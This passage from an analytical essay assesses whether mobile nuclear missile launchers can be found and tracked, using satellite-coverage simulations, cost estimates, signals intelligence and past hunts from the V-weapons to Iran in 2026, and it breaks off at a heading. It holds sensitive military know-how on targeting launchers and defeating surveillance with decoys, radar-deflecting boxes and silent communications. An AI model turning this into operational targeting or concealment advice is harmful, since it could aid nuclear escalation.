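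They expect uncertainty on both sides more than a lasting advantage for either. That would discourage a cautious attacker from attempting a disarming strike, but it would also leave the defender unsure whether its launchers were safe, which could push it to disperse them early or keep them ready to fire.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, turn a related contest into a simple model. Theirs concerns states that secretly build nuclear weapons and the inspectors and intelligence agencies that try to catch them, and has nothing to do with launchers. They define a relative advantage index:

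RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is the ability of a secret weapons programme to escape detection at time t, and D(t) is the ability of the outside world to detect it. P is set at 20 and D at 50, so the index, P(t) − D(t), starts at −30 and the detectors are ahead. P then follows an S-shaped curve, rising fast before levelling off, because commercial AI improves whether or not anyone intends it to help bomb-makers. D rises in steps because governments tend to improve inspections after a crisis has exposed a failure. If P climbed to 60 before D stepped up from 50 to 70, the index would go from −30 to +10 and back to −10, and a state that acted while the index was positive would have a better chance of escaping notice.

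Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect a general view that detection is ahead, and they present the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. The idea of temporary gaps applies to launchers better than the two curves do. Commercial AI has improved both image recognition and fakery, and the armies that hunt launchers buy new sensors without waiting for an inspection to fail. A positive index also would not show how many launchers an attacker would miss.

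## Simulations of satellite coverage and tracking

Simulations of satellites and drones estimate how many launchers would escape the sensors' view. They are also relevant to the best reply to the base-rate argument, which is to track each launcher continuously, starting at its garrison. In the published models, radar can see most of a small country's roads much of the time, but following particular trucks takes many more satellites.

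### North Korea's roads

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) gives the best-known estimate. It imagines a crisis in which American and allied forces hunt North Korea's launchers, and uses geospatial analysis to calculate on a digital map which stretches of road each sensor could see. It estimates that 20 SAR satellites could cover at least 90 percent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. It also estimates that eight drones with imaging and moving-target radar, four flying outside North Korean airspace and four inside it, could keep about 97 percent of the road network under constant watch if well placed.

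Those percentages measure the share of roads in view. Loss points out that the calculation assumes every launcher a sensor captures is also identified as a launcher. He accepts this as a reasonable way to isolate the effect of better sensors, but it leaves out the problem of identifying launchers, which detectors and analysts have to solve. Coverage therefore sets only an upper limit on recall. If 97 percent of launchers are in view and a detector flags 95 percent of those, it finds about 92 in 100.

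Coverage figures also leave out false alarms, which multiply with frequent passes. In the earlier road example, the detector raised 200 false alarms along 20,000 kilometres of road. With 90 percent of that road in view on each of 50 passes a day, it would raise about 9,000 false alarms daily. Many would be repeat detections of the same sheds and parked trailers, but each passing tanker would be a new one.

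Lieber and Press concede in their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, that finding concealed mobile forces remains a major challenge. But they argue that hiding them keeps getting harder, because sensors are more varied, observe for longer and send their data faster. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korea's weapons quoted in Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), doubted that anyone could combine so much data reliably and get it to commanders in time.

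The result also depends on the country. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik, 2017) notes that Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that it does not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. North Korea is narrow and has sea on two sides, so drones offshore can see far into it. Much of Russia and China is beyond their reach, and drones inside those countries would face much stronger air defences. Even in North Korea, the launchers operate from underground facilities, and drones watching the roads cannot see them while they are inside.

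### Following a launcher from the gate

A searcher with custody of a launcher, meaning continuous tracking, can identify it as it leaves its garrison, where that is easiest. A very large truck leaving a missile garrison is probably a launcher, and analysts can compare it with years of photographs of the same gate. After that, the searcher only has to avoid losing it, and with unbroken custody the detector's false-alarm rate would hardly matter. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the survival of mobile missiles depends largely on how hard it is to find them and track them long enough for weapons to arrive.

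The US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines in a similar way. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, describe how the submarines in the late 1960s had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. Seabed microphones detected them there, and an American submarine then followed each one, sometimes for its whole patrol. When the American submarine lost contact, the microphones and patrol aircraft could often find the Soviet submarine again. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built missiles with enough range to fire from near its own ports, so the US Navy had to look for the submarines in defended waters.

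Long and Green use this history to argue that civilian experts tend to underrate secret intelligence. In the 1950s, many analysts thought the United States could not locate Soviet air bases, while the government was locating them by interviewing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union. This example is a good reason not to treat public simulations as the limit of what a state can do. But launchers are harder to distinguish from their surroundings than submarines are, because few things in the open ocean sound like a submarine, while many trucks on a highway can resemble a launcher.

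### How quickly tracks are lost

Few sensors watch continuously, so the searcher must identify the truck it was following again after each gap in coverage. Suppose a satellite passes every 24 minutes, slightly more often than in Lieber and Press's scenario, which leaves 60 gaps a day. If the searcher picks the right truck 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it would still be following about 30 of 100 launchers after a day, since 0.98^60 is about 0.30.

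Identifying the launcher correctly 98 percent of the time is already hard. During a 24-minute gap in coverage, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can get 16 kilometres from where the searcher last saw it. It could then be anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometres, or 80,000 one-hectare patches. That base rate is barely better than the one in 100,000 of a search from scratch, so a single gap can erase most of what the searcher gained at the gate. Roads and the truck's last heading narrow the choice a great deal. But even if only nine other similar trucks remain, the searcher needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 440 to be 98 percent sure which one is the launcher.

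More satellites shorten the gaps between looks. The table assumes that the chance of an error at each look is proportional to the area the launcher could have reached since the last one, so halving the gap cuts that chance to a quarter. It also assumes that each satellite makes 2.5 passes per day, as in Lieber and Press's estimate, and that all 100 launchers keep moving.

| Time between looks | Satellites | Still tracked after 2 hours | After 6 hours | After a day |
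|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 24 | 90 | 74 | 30 |
| 12 minutes | 48 | 95 | 86 | 55 |
| 6 minutes | 96 | 98 | 93 | 74 |
| 3 minutes | 192 | 99 | 96 | 86 |
| 1 minute | 576 | more than 99 | 99 | 95 |

With these illustrative numbers, an attacker that strikes within two hours of dispersal needs far fewer satellites than one that has to wait out a long crisis.

Launchers don't drive all day, and the searcher is much less likely to lose one that stays parked in the open. If each launcher drives for two hours a day, it is moving during only five of the gaps between looks, even with looks 24 minutes apart, and 90 of the 100 tracks survive the first day. After five days, 60 survive. Errors may also cluster in difficult country. If half the launchers were in easy country and never lost, and the other half had a 96 percent chance of surviving each gap, the average chance per gap would still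 be 98 percent, but 54 tracks would survive a day of constant driving instead of 30. The launchers that escaped would mostly be those in difficult country, and the owner could learn to send more launchers there.

A searcher that picks the wrong truck after a gap in coverage will keep following it, perhaps with great confidence, and may not realize the track is lost. The defender can make this mistake more likely by sending several identical trucks out of a garrison or tunnel together, which brings back the decoy problem at the start of the track.

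### Trees, turns and flat-sided trucks

*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) examines these gaps for a fleet of 21 radar satellites that the United States was then planning. Li Bin, a Chinese arms-control scholar, modelled the satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, with each one watching a given point for about 13 minutes before the next took over. The target was a DF-31, an early Chinese road-mobile intercontinental missile, on a truck driving at 20 kilometres an hour.

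Obstacles beside the road cause the longest gaps. A radar in moving-target mode cannot detect a truck almost directly below it, because the echo from the ground swamps the signal, so in Li's model it works only when the satellite is less than 70 degrees above the horizon. A row of three-storey buildings three metres from the truck hides it from any satellite lower than 51 degrees on that side, so the radar can see the truck for less than a quarter of the satellite's pass. Beside a steep hillside, the radar can see it for slightly more than a quarter of the pass, and on an avenue of trees for almost none of it. Radars that use longer wavelengths see through leaves better, but their images are coarser.

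Turns cause shorter gaps. Moving-target radar measures only motion towards or away from the satellite, so a truck moving at right angles to the line of sight appears stationary. Li calculated that his truck would disappear for 36 to 100 seconds whenever it was heading within about 7 degrees of that angle, and would travel 200 to 560 metres before the radar detected it again. This hardly matters on an empty road, but at a busy junction the radar data would not show which of the reappearing trucks was the launcher.

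The owner could also shrink the echo by putting the launcher in a flat-sided metal box that reflects the radar's pulses away from the satellite. Radar engineers measure the strength of an echo as an area, and Li assumed 10 square metres for an ordinary launcher. To keep the same coverage, the United States would need 50 satellites if the box cut the echo to 2 square metres, 200 at 0.2, and more than 2,000 at 0.01, the theoretical limit. Real boxes have gaps, wheels and a cab, so an echo of 0.01 square metres is unrealistic. A cut to 2 square metres seems plausible and would more than double the fleet needed.

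Li's strongest results depend on only one satellite being in view at a time, looking from one direction. He acknowledges that if several were in view, one would usually have a good angle, but he thought such a fleet too expensive. His argument also relies on China choosing when to move its launchers. He recommended relocating a few occasionally in peacetime, without warheads, in cloudy weather and along sheltered roads. Any launcher the searcher lost track of in peacetime would already be hidden when a crisis began.

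### Fifty satellites and several hundred billion dollars

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, combines the steps of finding and attacking mobile launchers in one model. MacDonald designed several satellite fleets and estimated how well each would detect launchers by Monte Carlo simulation, running a situation many times with random variations and counting the results. The model also represents the searcher's uncertainty about where each launcher is. The attack planner then covers the launchers' possible locations with tiles, each the area one weapon would destroy. MacDonald ran the model for attacks on a large nuclear power and a smaller one, with forces based on real ones.

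He found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 radar satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that several countermeasures, some cheap and others already available, would defeat such a fleet, so he doubted that it would threaten mobile missiles much.

Li's paper contains a simple version of the tiling, which shows why the age of a sighting matters. He assumed that a missile from a submarine takes 14 minutes to arrive and that its 100-kiloton warhead destroys any launcher within r = 2.875 kilometres. If a launcher moves at speed v for time t, it is somewhere in a circle of radius v × t. Chinese roads average 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre, and one warhead covers 2r of road, so the number of warheads needed is:

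n = 0.17 × π × (v × t)² / 2r

If launchers move at 40 kilometres an hour, the attacker needs 8 warheads for each launcher whose position it knows at the moment of firing. If the sighting is already 24 minutes old, the launcher has 38 minutes to move before the warheads arrive, and the number rises to 60. For 20 launchers, the totals are 160 and 1,200 warheads. Retargeting also takes time. Long and Green cite a 1988 American analysis that found a way to give ten land-based missiles new targets in just under 12 minutes, a delay that would raise Li's figure from 8 to 28. The US Air Force has since upgraded the system. Li concluded that driving around would not save a force of 20 launchers whose positions the United States knew, so China had to hide them.

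MacDonald's price fits older official estimates. In 1998 the Pentagon proposed a fleet of 24 satellites that was supposed to cost less than $10 billion over 20 years. Congress ended the programme in 2000 because it didn't trust the cost estimates or the schedule. Fetter and Sankaran report that in 2007 the Congressional Budget Office priced a fleet of 21 satellites at $33–46 billion to design and build and another $33–49 billion to operate for 20 years. At the same cost per satellite, a fleet of 50 would cost roughly $160–230 billion.

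Even that fleet could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. In moving-target mode, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time, on the most optimistic assumptions. Raising the imaging figure to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites.

### Cheaper satellites

Since then, radar satellites have become far cheaper. ICEYE's small satellites cost $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for an extra satellite in the 2007 study. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each can search only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as a large one. Matching the 21 large satellites would take about 2,100 small ones, at $11–21 billion. If they lasted five years, the attacker would have to buy the fleet four times in 20 years, for $42–84 billion, not much less than the large satellites would have cost to build and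 operate. Finding slow trucks would probably take still more satellites or larger antennas.

Mass production could cut the cost much further. SpaceX builds its Starlink communication satellites for about $250,000 each and had more than 5,800 working in orbit by April 2024. If small radar satellites ever cost $1 million each, 2,100 of them would cost about $2 billion, and price would no longer be a strong argument against custody. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently, though software would still have to recognise the launchers.

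Governments and companies are building large satellite fleets, but some help more with custody than others. New Space Economy, a trade website, reports that the US spy-satellite agency's Starshield fleet, a relative of Starlink, has passed 200 satellites and provides near-real-time coverage. Their sensors are secret. Defense One's *'Hybrid constellations' are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026) reports that Vantor, an American imaging company, announced plans in April 2026 to expand its fleet so that it could photograph any place on Earth every 15 minutes. Some of the new satellites would resolve details of 20 centimetres, so a launcher would appear about 100 pixels long.

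Vantor's cameras would make 96 passes a day, but only about 29 would produce useful pictures, because there is clear daylight only about 30 percent of the time. A launcher that drives through a ten-hour night at 40 kilometres an hour could be 400 kilometres away by morning. Cameras can help confirm which truck is which, but radar has to track them through darkness and cloud.

The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that combining radar and cameras makes hiding much harder, because a missile crew has to defeat both at once. It adds that such systems depend heavily on data networks and satellite links, which the defender can also attack.

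### Radios and phones

A searcher can sometimes recover a lost track, for example by using signals. Suppose it loses 2 percent of its tracks in each gap but recovers a share a of the lost ones before the next look. In the long run, the share of launchers it follows settles at a / (a + 0.02). If it recovers 10 percent each time, it follows 83 of 100 launchers, and if it recovers 40 percent, it follows 95. Without any recovery, the number eventually falls to zero.

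Long and Green write that a launcher travels with a command vehicle, a support vehicle with a kitchen, a fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle, all of which may communicate by radio. Satellites that pick up the same transmission from different positions can locate its source. An older US Navy system reportedly did this with an error of several kilometres. A detector searching a circle three kilometres in radius would raise about three false flags, so about a quarter of its flags there would be correct.

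Listening to the messages could be more precise, but the searcher may have to break a code. If crews regularly report that they have reached a numbered site, an eavesdropper who mapped the sites in peacetime can tell where the crews are. Long and Green think the United States had some success with such methods against Soviet mobile missiles in the 1980s. Their evidence is only suggestive. Censors removed two pages on the subject from an official history, and a Russian officer cites Western press reports that intercepted radio traffic revealed the positions of missiles carried by train.

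According to the same history, American planners aimed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force. Meeting that goal could have left a quarter to half of the force intact, so it suits damage limitation much better than a disarming strike.

Companies now sell radio location as a service. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* describes HawkEye 360, an American company with 30 satellites that detect and locate transmissions. A crew member's phone could be more useful to a searcher than a military radio, because it keeps the same identity as it moves from mast to mast. An attacker who had matched the phone to the crew in peacetime, and could read the network's records, might pick out the crew's truck from others after losing track of it for any length of time. The crew can avoid this by leaving their phones behind, or mislead the searcher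 by sending the phones in another truck.

Fetter and Sankaran list similar defences for military radio, including very short bursts, rapid changes of frequency, laser links and land lines. They think a defender could cheaply set up hundreds of false transmitters for every real one, and that generative AI could make the false traffic hard to distinguish from real traffic.

Long and Green argue, however, that crews who rely on land lines or messengers instead of radio are hard to command, and that a government that lost touch with them would have to let them decide for themselves when to fire. Slow communication is less of a problem for a country that does not plan to retaliate at once. In a Chinese exercise that Li describes, the crews began their patrol after a simulated nuclear attack, fitted the warheads on the fifth day and practised the launch on the eighth.

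## The Scud hunt of 1991 and other air campaigns against hidden launchers

Simulations can estimate which roads a sensor would see, but not how often a crew under pressure would find a launcher or mistake something else for one. Past wars offer some evidence on that. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition spent six weeks hunting the trucks from which Iraq fired Scud missiles. Its aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile force, and the official American study of the air campaign could not confirm that any of them had destroyed a mobile launcher. The Scuds carried conventional warheads and the coalition was not attempting a disarming strike, but its targets were likewise rare, hidden and mobile.

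### A hundred claims, no confirmed kills

Iraq fired 88 Scuds at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The missiles were too inaccurate to do much military damage, but coalition leaders feared that Israel would strike back and Arab members would then leave the alliance. Kipphut (2003), in *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts*, counts 1,460 strikes on Scud-related targets. About half hit fixed launch sites or possible hiding places such as highway overpasses, and another 30 percent hit factories and other infrastructure. Only 15 percent, or roughly 220, targeted vehicles that crews thought were mobile launchers. According to *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a 2026 essay on air power and mobile missiles, about 1,000 more patrols set out to hunt launchers but attacked something else.

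Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces about 20 more. Loss quotes the official study, the Gulf War Air Power Survey, as finding it impossible to confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any. The Survey acknowledged that aircraft might have destroyed a few.

The 100 claims of destroyed launchers were implausible, because postwar analysis put Iraq's whole force at about 36. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND study, cites a UN count of 19 launchers left after the war. If both figures are right, Iraq lost at most 17 launchers to all causes, including accidents, and at least 83 of the claims were wrong. Both figures are uncertain, however. According to a Pentagon study, 36 was probably too low, and another source puts the number of surviving launchers at ten.

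Most of the claims came from attacks that destroyed decoys, tanker trucks whose heat and radar returns matched those of a launcher, or other objects that resembled one. On 30 January the US command showed reporters a film of an F-15E strike and said it had hit at least three launchers, but the vehicles were probably commercial fuel trucks. Some of Iraq's decoys came from East Germany, and UN inspectors could not tell the best ones from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards.

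On these figures, the precision of the claims was between 0 and about 17 percent, even though crews had usually seen what they were attacking. They were using infrared sensors, mostly at night and from high altitude, which made targets much harder to identify than in the clean radar images of the Air Force's later experiments.

### Launchers that nobody saw

Before the war, American intelligence knew of 28 launch positions at five fixed complexes in western Iraq, and planners hoped that destroying them would largely end the threat to Israel. Iraq fired none of its 88 missiles from these positions. Most of its mobile launchers had probably left their bases by the end of August 1990, nearly five months before the bombing began. American analysts noticed vehicles disappearing a few at a time but did not know where they had gone.

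The Iraqis hid their launchers in gullies, culverts, buildings and hardened aircraft shelters, and under highway bridges. Soviet crews could take 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour. They avoided transmissions that would give away their positions, and took their orders by land line or courier. Kipphut writes that American planners had counted on one to three hours' warning of a launch. In December 1990 the Defense Intelligence Agency had told them that the crews would need no more than an hour, and that the signs the planners were relying on would not appear.

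The planners had based their expectations on how Soviet crews exercised and how Iraq had fought Iran in the 1980s, but the Iraqis then changed their procedures. A detector trained on peacetime images of launchers would face the same risk.

Aircraft with moving-target radar watched the launch areas but rarely picked out a launcher moving from a hide site to a launch point. A better image detector could not have seen into the culverts, but it might have helped during the half hour when the launcher stood in the open. If radar satellites passed every 24 minutes, a launcher exposed for 30 minutes would appear in at least one image. The attacker would then have less than half an hour to receive the image, check the detection and deliver a weapon.

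### Launchers found too late

A launch showed where the launcher was, which got around the base-rate problem. American infrared satellites detected the heat of the rocket's exhaust, and, according to GulfLINK, the US Defense Department's website on the war, US Space Command passed the alerts to commanders in the region. A soldier in the SAS, the British special forces regiment that hunted launchers in western Iraq, recalled that the fireball was visible from thirty miles across open desert.

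After a launch, searchers had to find the launcher, and Iraqi crews could leave within minutes of firing. Patrolling aircrews saw a launch on 42 occasions but could locate the target well enough to release weapons on only eight. More than 80 percent of the launches took place at night, and Iraqi crews often fired under low cloud, which hampered aircraft trying to respond.

Delay doesn't explain all of these failures. In late 1990 the US Air Force tested F-111F, F-15E and F-16 aircraft against a real Scud launcher, giving the crews its exact coordinates. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* reports that the crews had less than a 50 percent chance of finding the launcher, and that it was "virtually impossible to find" when the missile was not upright. Some crews in 1991 may therefore have flown over a launcher that had not yet moved without seeing it. Israeli officials blamed cautious tactics, since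 the patrols usually stayed above 15,000 feet and circled near the launch areas instead of over them.

Sharper images and better recognition software might have helped a crew whose sensors could not pick out a parked truck at known coordinates, but faster weapons would not have.

Special forces on the ground could get a closer look, but their reports took longer to lead to an attack. A British team's sighting went to the air command centre in Riyadh, then to a radar aircraft, and then to a strike aircraft. At least 50 minutes passed between identifying a target and bombing it. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 33 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 3,500 square kilometres. Frustrated by the wait, some teams attacked vehicles themselves with shoulder-fired missiles. The teams also had to cover about 75,000 square kilometres of western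 Iraq, by the estimate of General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander.

### Why Iraq fired less

Iraq launched 33 missiles in the first week (4.7 a day) and 55 in the remaining 36 days (about 1.5 a day). Defenders of the hunt argued that it had forced crews to keep looking for new launch sites and made large salvos harder. The Gulf War Air Power Survey also credited the hunt with disrupting launches, though not with destroying many launchers.

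That explanation is plausible but hard to test. Iraq had 62 complete missiles left at the end of the war, so it had not run out. But it may have planned to fire most heavily at the start, and the launch rate partly recovered in the last two weeks. The RAND study of special forces allows a rough comparison. Special forces hunted in the west, where Iraq fired at Israel, but not in the southern area where it fired at Saudi Arabia. After the first week, the launch rates against Israel and the Arab states were about the same, so the ground teams probably added little. Air patrols covered both areas, so the comparison doesn't show their effect.

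If the hunt did cause the drop, that would matter a good deal for damage limitation but not for a disarming strike, because the surviving launchers could still fire later.

### German V-weapons, 1943 to 1945

The coalition faced a problem the Allies had met in the Second World War. Germany attacked Britain and other targets with the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that took off from a ramp, and the V-2, the first ballistic missile used in war. The Allied campaign against both weapons, called Crossbow, used 68,913 sorties and 136,789 tons of bombs by Kipphut's count. Germany still fired about 15,500 missiles, so the Allies dropped almost nine tons of bombs for every missile Germany fired.

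The early campaign went well because the targets could not move. Allied photo analysts catalogued 96 large V-1 launch sites in northern France, and the bombing was so effective that Germany used no more than two of them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that attacks on the whole system delayed the weapons by three to six months, long enough for the Allies to land in Normandy first.

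Germany then switched to small sites with prefabricated buildings and heavy camouflage. The Allies had identified more than 60 of these sites before the first V-1 struck England in June 1944, but bombing them made little difference to the rate of fire, so detection was only part of the problem. The V-2 crews were harder to find because their launchers were mobile and their firing sites small and well hidden.

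In the summer of 1944 Germany averaged just over 80 launches a day, despite thousands of sorties against more than 250 targets. German sources maintained that air attack never directly prevented a launch, because the Allies either had not seen the site or arrived too late. British political pressure kept heavy bombers attacking the large fixed sites even after intelligence had confirmed in July that they were out of action. In the end, ground forces had to overrun the launch areas.

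The campaign is a better guide to how a defender adapts than to what modern weapons could do to a launcher whose position is known, because bombers in 1944 often missed even large targets. Allied analysts succeeded in detecting the large sites, and Germany responded by building sites that were harder to find and cheaper to replace. Searching also took a large effort long before satellites. Between May 1943 and March 1944, almost 40 percent of Allied reconnaissance sorties over Europe supported the campaign, and they produced more than 1.25 million photographs.

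### Kosovo, 1999

NATO claimed that its eleven-week air war against Serbia in 1999 destroyed about a third of Serbian armour. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* reports, however, that NATO's own inspectors found fewer than 20 destroyed tanks, a similar number of artillery pieces and fewer than ten armoured personnel carriers. Serbian forces could have removed some wrecks before the inspectors arrived, so those counts may be low.

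The essay draws on work published in 2001 by the political scientist Daryl Press, who later argued, together with Keir Lieber, that concealment is becoming less effective. A parked vehicle gives off little heat or noise, so aircrews had trouble finding it and, after an attack, telling whether it was destroyed. Several crews could strike the same wreck and each report a kill. Iraqi troops had exploited this in 1991 by placing wreckage beside working vehicles to make the vehicles look destroyed.

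Such mistakes can inflate the claims even when every target really was a tank. They also affect checking the result, the last step in a disarming strike. Software that recognises tanks would solve the problem only if it could also tell a damaged tank from an intact one.

Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002), in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, a summary of a RAND study for the US Air Force, explain why Serbian units were so hard to find. The units moved in small groups, hid in woods and mixed with civilians. Wide-area radars were poor at telling military vehicles from civilian ones, and the cameras that could do so covered a small area and needed a lot of human attention. Detected units could also leave before aircraft were ready to attack, so Vick and colleagues wanted the whole process to take minutes instead of hours or days.

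NATO's strict rules for protecting civilians also prevented it from attacking some targets it had found. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons would probably have fewer such restrictions. Hiding launchers among civilians would still make them harder to identify, but it might not stop an attack.

### What American forces tried to fix

Vick and colleagues proposed combining wide-area search with automatic filtering, so that people would see detailed images of only a few candidates. For mobile missiles in China, they suggested watching the roads continuously with radar satellites or stealthy drones. Software would discard every vehicle that was the wrong size for a launcher. Another radar mode would image the rest, and a second program would discard those that did not match a template. Human controllers would examine what was left and send hypersonic weapons, which would release smaller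 weapons to search for the vehicle on their own.

If 100 launchers shared the roads with a million other heavy vehicles, the filtering software would have to reject 99.99 percent of the others for even half the images reaching the controllers to show a launcher. The technology of the time could not do this, and Vick and colleagues acknowledged that American forces could not routinely find, identify and destroy such targets. Machine learning has improved the filters since then, but neural networks that classify radar images are still much less accurate in unfamiliar scenes.

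They also proposed a faster response to launch flashes. An infrared satellite would spot the flash, and a bomber waiting outside Chinese airspace would fire a weapon that flew at eight times the speed of sound. The weapon could cover 1,000 kilometres in about seven minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would move almost 5 kilometres in that time, so the radar satellite would have to follow it. This plan deals with the launchers that the coalition found too late in 1991, but it can't stop a launcher from firing its first missile.

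Stanley (2006), in *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment*, argued that the United States had spent billions of dollars on precision weapons and surveillance since 1991 but had no community of specialists responsible for hunting mobile missiles. He recommended creating one, with its own school and regular exercises, and adopting RAND's plan for mobile missiles.

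A 1995 exercise, Roving Sands, suggests that much work remained. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* reports that 17 percent of the friendly air effort went against simulated ballistic missiles in the first five days but degraded the enemy's missile infrastructure by only 40 percent.

The United States prepared much more thoroughly to hunt Scuds before invading Iraq in 2003 than it had in 1991. Loss describes a federation of fifteen intelligence agencies and military commands that identified likely launch areas, or "Scud baskets", before the war, which was a sensible way to raise the base rate. But Iraq fired no Scuds in that war, so the preparations were never tested against a campaign like that of 1991. The hunts for Iranian launchers in 2025 and 2026 are a more recent test.

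### How good a guide is 1991?

Long and Green argue that intelligence on mobile nuclear forces need not be poor. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* supports this with evidence that Soviet submarines were tracked and, less conclusively, that Soviet mobile missiles were tracked through their radio traffic. Ross (2015) notes in *Article Review 41* that their history also covers later work with drones and satellites that intercept signals.

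The Scud hunt may be a poor guide to a hunt for nuclear launchers for several reasons. One is that the United States had studied Soviet nuclear forces for decades, but by 1991 had made little effort to plan for mobile Scuds. Kipphut found that none of the 293 targets on the US regional command's list for a July 1990 exercise was a Scud facility. Planners developed a strategy for attacking the launchers only after missiles had begun to hit Israel. An attacker planning a disarming strike would probably have watched the garrisons for years and tried to follow each launcher as it left.

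Iraqi crews could also do without radio because they needed few instructions, but a government may be less willing to give nuclear crews that much freedom. An intercontinental launcher is longer than a Scud launcher and travels with several support vehicles, which makes it easier to recognise than one truck in the desert. North Korea's smaller launchers are closer to the Iraqi case.

Nuclear weapons would also make exact locations less important. The 100-kiloton warhead in Li's calculation would destroy any launcher within an area of about 26 square kilometres. In 1991, F-15E crews usually could not find a Scud launcher even when they knew which square mile (2.6 square kilometres) it had just fired from. A nuclear attacker would not need to see the launcher, as long as it stayed in the area. One warhead could also cover a launcher and any decoys parked close to it. But a launcher driving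 at 40 kilometres an hour could leave the area in less than five minutes, well before the missile arrived.

These are good reasons not to infer that a modern search for nuclear launchers would also end without a confirmed kill, but they do not show that it would find nearly all the launchers. Ross notes that Long and Green often describe American capabilities with words such as "likely" and "could have", and Long and Green themselves caution readers against attributing stronger claims to them. Even meeting the Cold War goal of destroying at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force could have fallen short of a disarming strike.

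In other ways, the coalition had an easier task in 1991. It controlled the air over mostly open desert, faced only a few dozen launchers, and could keep hunting for six weeks. Each launch showed roughly where a launcher was. An attacker attempting a disarming strike on Russia or China would have none of these advantages.

The Gulf War also shows how easily an attacker can misjudge its success. By mid-February 1991, commanders had many reports of destroyed launchers, some backed by convincing video, and Iraq was firing far fewer missiles than in the first week. The reports and the lower launch rate seemed to support each other, but most of the reports were wrong, and the launch rate then rose again. The full extent of Iraq's decoy programme became clear only months after the war.

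## The hunts for Iranian launchers in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States have since hunted launchers with nearly all the advantages the coalition lacked in 1991. Israel fought Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and Israel and the United States attacked it together on 28 February 2026. Their aircraft met little opposition over much of Iran, armed drones circled above its missile bases, and in 2026 American planners used AI to speed up targeting. They destroyed far more launchers than the coalition was confirmed to have destroyed in 1991, but the number is disputed. Estimates of the share of its launchers that Iran still had in the spring of 2026 range from a fifth to three-quarters.

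### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked by surprise at about three in the morning on 13 June. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026) reports that about 200 fighters hit more than 100 targets and killed the general who ran Iran's missile force, along with several of his deputies. ProPublica reports that about 70 commandos on the ground, working for Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, opened fire on preselected air-defence batteries and missile launchers. Iran launched no missiles for the first eighteen hours, according to *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, an article from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America.

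Israel's claims then rose quickly. On 16 June the IDF (2025), Israel's military, said it had destroyed a third of Iran's launchers, or more than 120 according to its spokesman. Three days later sources told The Jerusalem Post that the share was close to half. The newspaper expected that once 50 to 70 percent were destroyed, Iran could fire only 10 to 30 missiles at a time, which Israel could shoot down much more easily. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 19, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) noted that other Israeli claims were already as high as two-thirds, yet Iran kept firing. Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles at Israel during the war, according to PBS's *AP report*.

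The number of launchers Iran started with was also uncertain. Senior IDF sources told The Jerusalem Post that Iran had about 400 before the war, so half would be 200. QOSHE's *Buried but not out, Iran’s ballistic missiles remain potent threat despite airstrikes* (2026), a copy of a Times of Israel article, reports that Israeli officials had also claimed 80 percent of 500, or 400.

*Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions* (Binnie, 2025), written for the defence publisher Janes, is one of the few outside checks on Israel's claims. The spokesman had said that Israel destroyed the 120 launchers in a single night, but another official said the next day that the figure covered the whole campaign. An Israeli video from the first day showed the destruction of a launcher that Iran bought in the 1980s. It can fire only Scud-type missiles, which cannot reach Israel, and observers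 suspected that it was one of several that Iran had left in the open at a base. Satellite photographs confirmed heavy damage at a base near Kermanshah, including to three tall sheds where crews raise missiles for maintenance, but could not show whether launchers had been inside. Israel had also hit only some of the base's tunnel entrances, and Iran might be able to clear the damage.

Israel's estimate that Iran had about 470 launchers before the 2026 war is another reason for doubt. To reach that number in eight months, Iran would have had to add 270 launchers if the June war had left it with 200, or 370 if it had left 100. Iran did rebuild its missile stock quickly, from about 1,300 to 2,500 in that time by Israeli estimates, according to The Yeshiva World's *Officials Stunned By Iran’s Rapid Military Recovery After 2026 War* (2026). It may also have dug out trapped launchers. But some of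 the difference could be launchers that Israel had wrongly counted as destroyed.

### The count from March to November 2026

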